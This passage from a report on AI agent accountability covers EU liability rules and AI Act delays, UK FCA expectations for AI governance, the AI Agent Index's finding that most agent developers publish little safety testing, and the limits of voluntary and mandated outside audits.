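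The directive wouldn't help the clinic recover its 4,000 euros or compensate the dental practice for its lost day. Only individuals can claim under it, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data, with exceptions for things used purely for work. A patient might have a claim if a defect in an agent caused them physical harm. The directive works through national laws, so if a country passes its law late, an injured person suing a company there may have to rely on the older rules.

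The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies but doesn't itself entitle victims to compensation. Its rules for high-risk systems, including those on logging and human oversight, were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July delayed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover. The delay affects liability because a court may presume a product is defective if it breaches a mandatory safety requirement, and claimants can't rely on a breach of these rules until they apply.

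### Named managers in British finance

Since 2016, banks in the United Kingdom have had to assign areas of their business to named senior managers, and regulators can penalise a manager who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. This is close to the opposite of a moral crumple zone, because the person held responsible has the power to change the system.

On 19 October 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms, published examples of how firms handle AI well and badly. The publication contains 20 short case studies and covers AI that firms build, buy or use inside another product (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking*, 2026). The FCA expects a firm to be able to explain who oversees its AI models from day to day and who is ultimately accountable for deploying them (Mondaq, *UK FCA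 Guidance On AI In Financial Services*, 2026). The Mondaq article, written by a law firm, advises firms to map every use of AI first, including use by outside suppliers, since a firm can't assign an owner to an agent it doesn't know about.

*FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that some firms added governance only after deployment, or did not adapt their monitoring as their systems changed. Yet agents are already common in the financial sector. *AI In Financial Services* (Legal 500, 2026) cites a survey by the FCA and the Bank of England that 105 firms answered in full. Those firms don't represent the whole sector, but 80% of them had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out.

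The guidance applies existing duties and creates no new ones. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) summarises its message as a ban on outsourcing responsibility to algorithms, vendors or language models. However, the FCA plans to extend its major-incident reporting rules to significant AI failures and near-misses, and to develop a framework for agents' identity, authority and accountability.

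In the purchasing example, these rules apply to the bank, not the clinic. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that the regulator wants firms to work out how they would recognise a customer's agent, what the customer has allowed it to do, and whether to accept its payment instructions. A bank that accepts them should also consider what it might owe if something goes wrong. The bank may therefore have a named manager for such payments while the clinic has nobody in charge of the agent that sends them.

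### What the developers of 30 agents disclose

Every method of assigning responsibility so far depends on evidence about what a party knew and did. Before anything goes wrong, outsiders mostly have to rely on what developers publish. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured how much developers publish.

The researchers chose 30 agents from 95 candidates. Each was publicly available, general-purpose and able to act with limited supervision, and either attracted wide interest or came from a major developer. Twelve were chat products with tools, five worked mainly through a browser or device, and 13 automated business tasks. Seven of the researchers looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent in public documents, websites and demonstrations, and a second researcher checked each entry. The developers had four weeks to correct the results, but only four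 of the 30 sent substantive comments.

| What the public can find out | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No results from the developer's own safety tests | 25 |
| No information about testing by third parties | 23 |
| No documented practice of telling people they are dealing with AI | 21 |
| A documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| A stable identifier and network addresses that websites can check | 7 |
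| Traffic presented as coming from an ordinary Chrome browser | 6 |
| A safety document about the agent itself, not only its model | 4 |

Staufer and colleagues found documented third-party testing for only three products: Anthropic's Claude, and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. Of 240 entries about safety, 135 were blank. Claude Code had information in all eight safety categories, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus had it in one. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests. Staufer and colleagues report four safety documents in one passage and two in another, so that count is slightly uncertain.

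The low count of agent-specific documents matters because nearly all the agents ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and a developer can publish extensive tests of a model without testing what happens once it has a payment tool and a memory. Responsibility is also harder to trace when a company assembles an agent from other companies' parts. Staufer and colleagues describe HubSpot's agent builder, where HubSpot can't foresee every use and the business customer can't inspect the model. HubSpot reports that an outside company tested its defences, but publishes neither the method nor the results.

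The Index measures how much developers disclose, not how safe their agents are. A developer may run careful tests and keep them private, and the researchers did not test any agents. The Index's information also stops at the end of 2025, before the incidents and promises of 2026. A purchasing agent built only for clinics would not have qualified for inclusion, so the clinic would have to ask its developer directly. It could request test results for the complete agent, the name of whoever did the testing, and permission to show both to its bank and insurer.

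### Promises of outside scrutiny

In September 2026 the largest developers promised outsiders more access. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, committed his company to embedded third-party evaluators, meaning outside experts who work inside the company. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord with President Trump that calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding".

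METR and Redwood's review of the Hugging Face intrusion produced findings that embarrassed OpenAI, but it did not cover the company's handling of the incident, and OpenAI could redact parts of the review. An embedded evaluator would face similar limits unless the company gave up the power to choose the questions, end the arrangement or block publication.

New York City's experience shows that even a compulsory audit can reveal little. Since 2023, employers there that rely heavily on software to screen applicants have had to obtain an independent audit for bias and publish a summary. For *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits. They could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their software is covered and don't have to say so if it isn't.

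State laws on the most advanced models rely mainly on disclosure. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required large developers to hire independent auditors every year. Its successor, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and state how far they used outside evaluators, but it does not require an audit. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also centres on published safety plans and incident reports.

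Some of the September promises could still become enforceable. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that deceives consumers, for example by advertising an outside check that never happened. In Europe, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a code of practice that, with exceptions, calls for independent evaluation of their riskiest models. The code is voluntary, but signatories use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of such models for breaching the Act.

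California's law offers the most direct route. A large developer must comply with its own published framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to a million dollars for each violation. If Anthropic or OpenAI wrote embedded evaluators into its framework, dropping them without notice could be a violation. But the company could remove the commitment by publishing the change and the reasons for it within 30 days. The framework also needs to cover only catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage. A developer could comply fully without letting any outsider examine how its agents pay invoices or claim priority for scarce stock.
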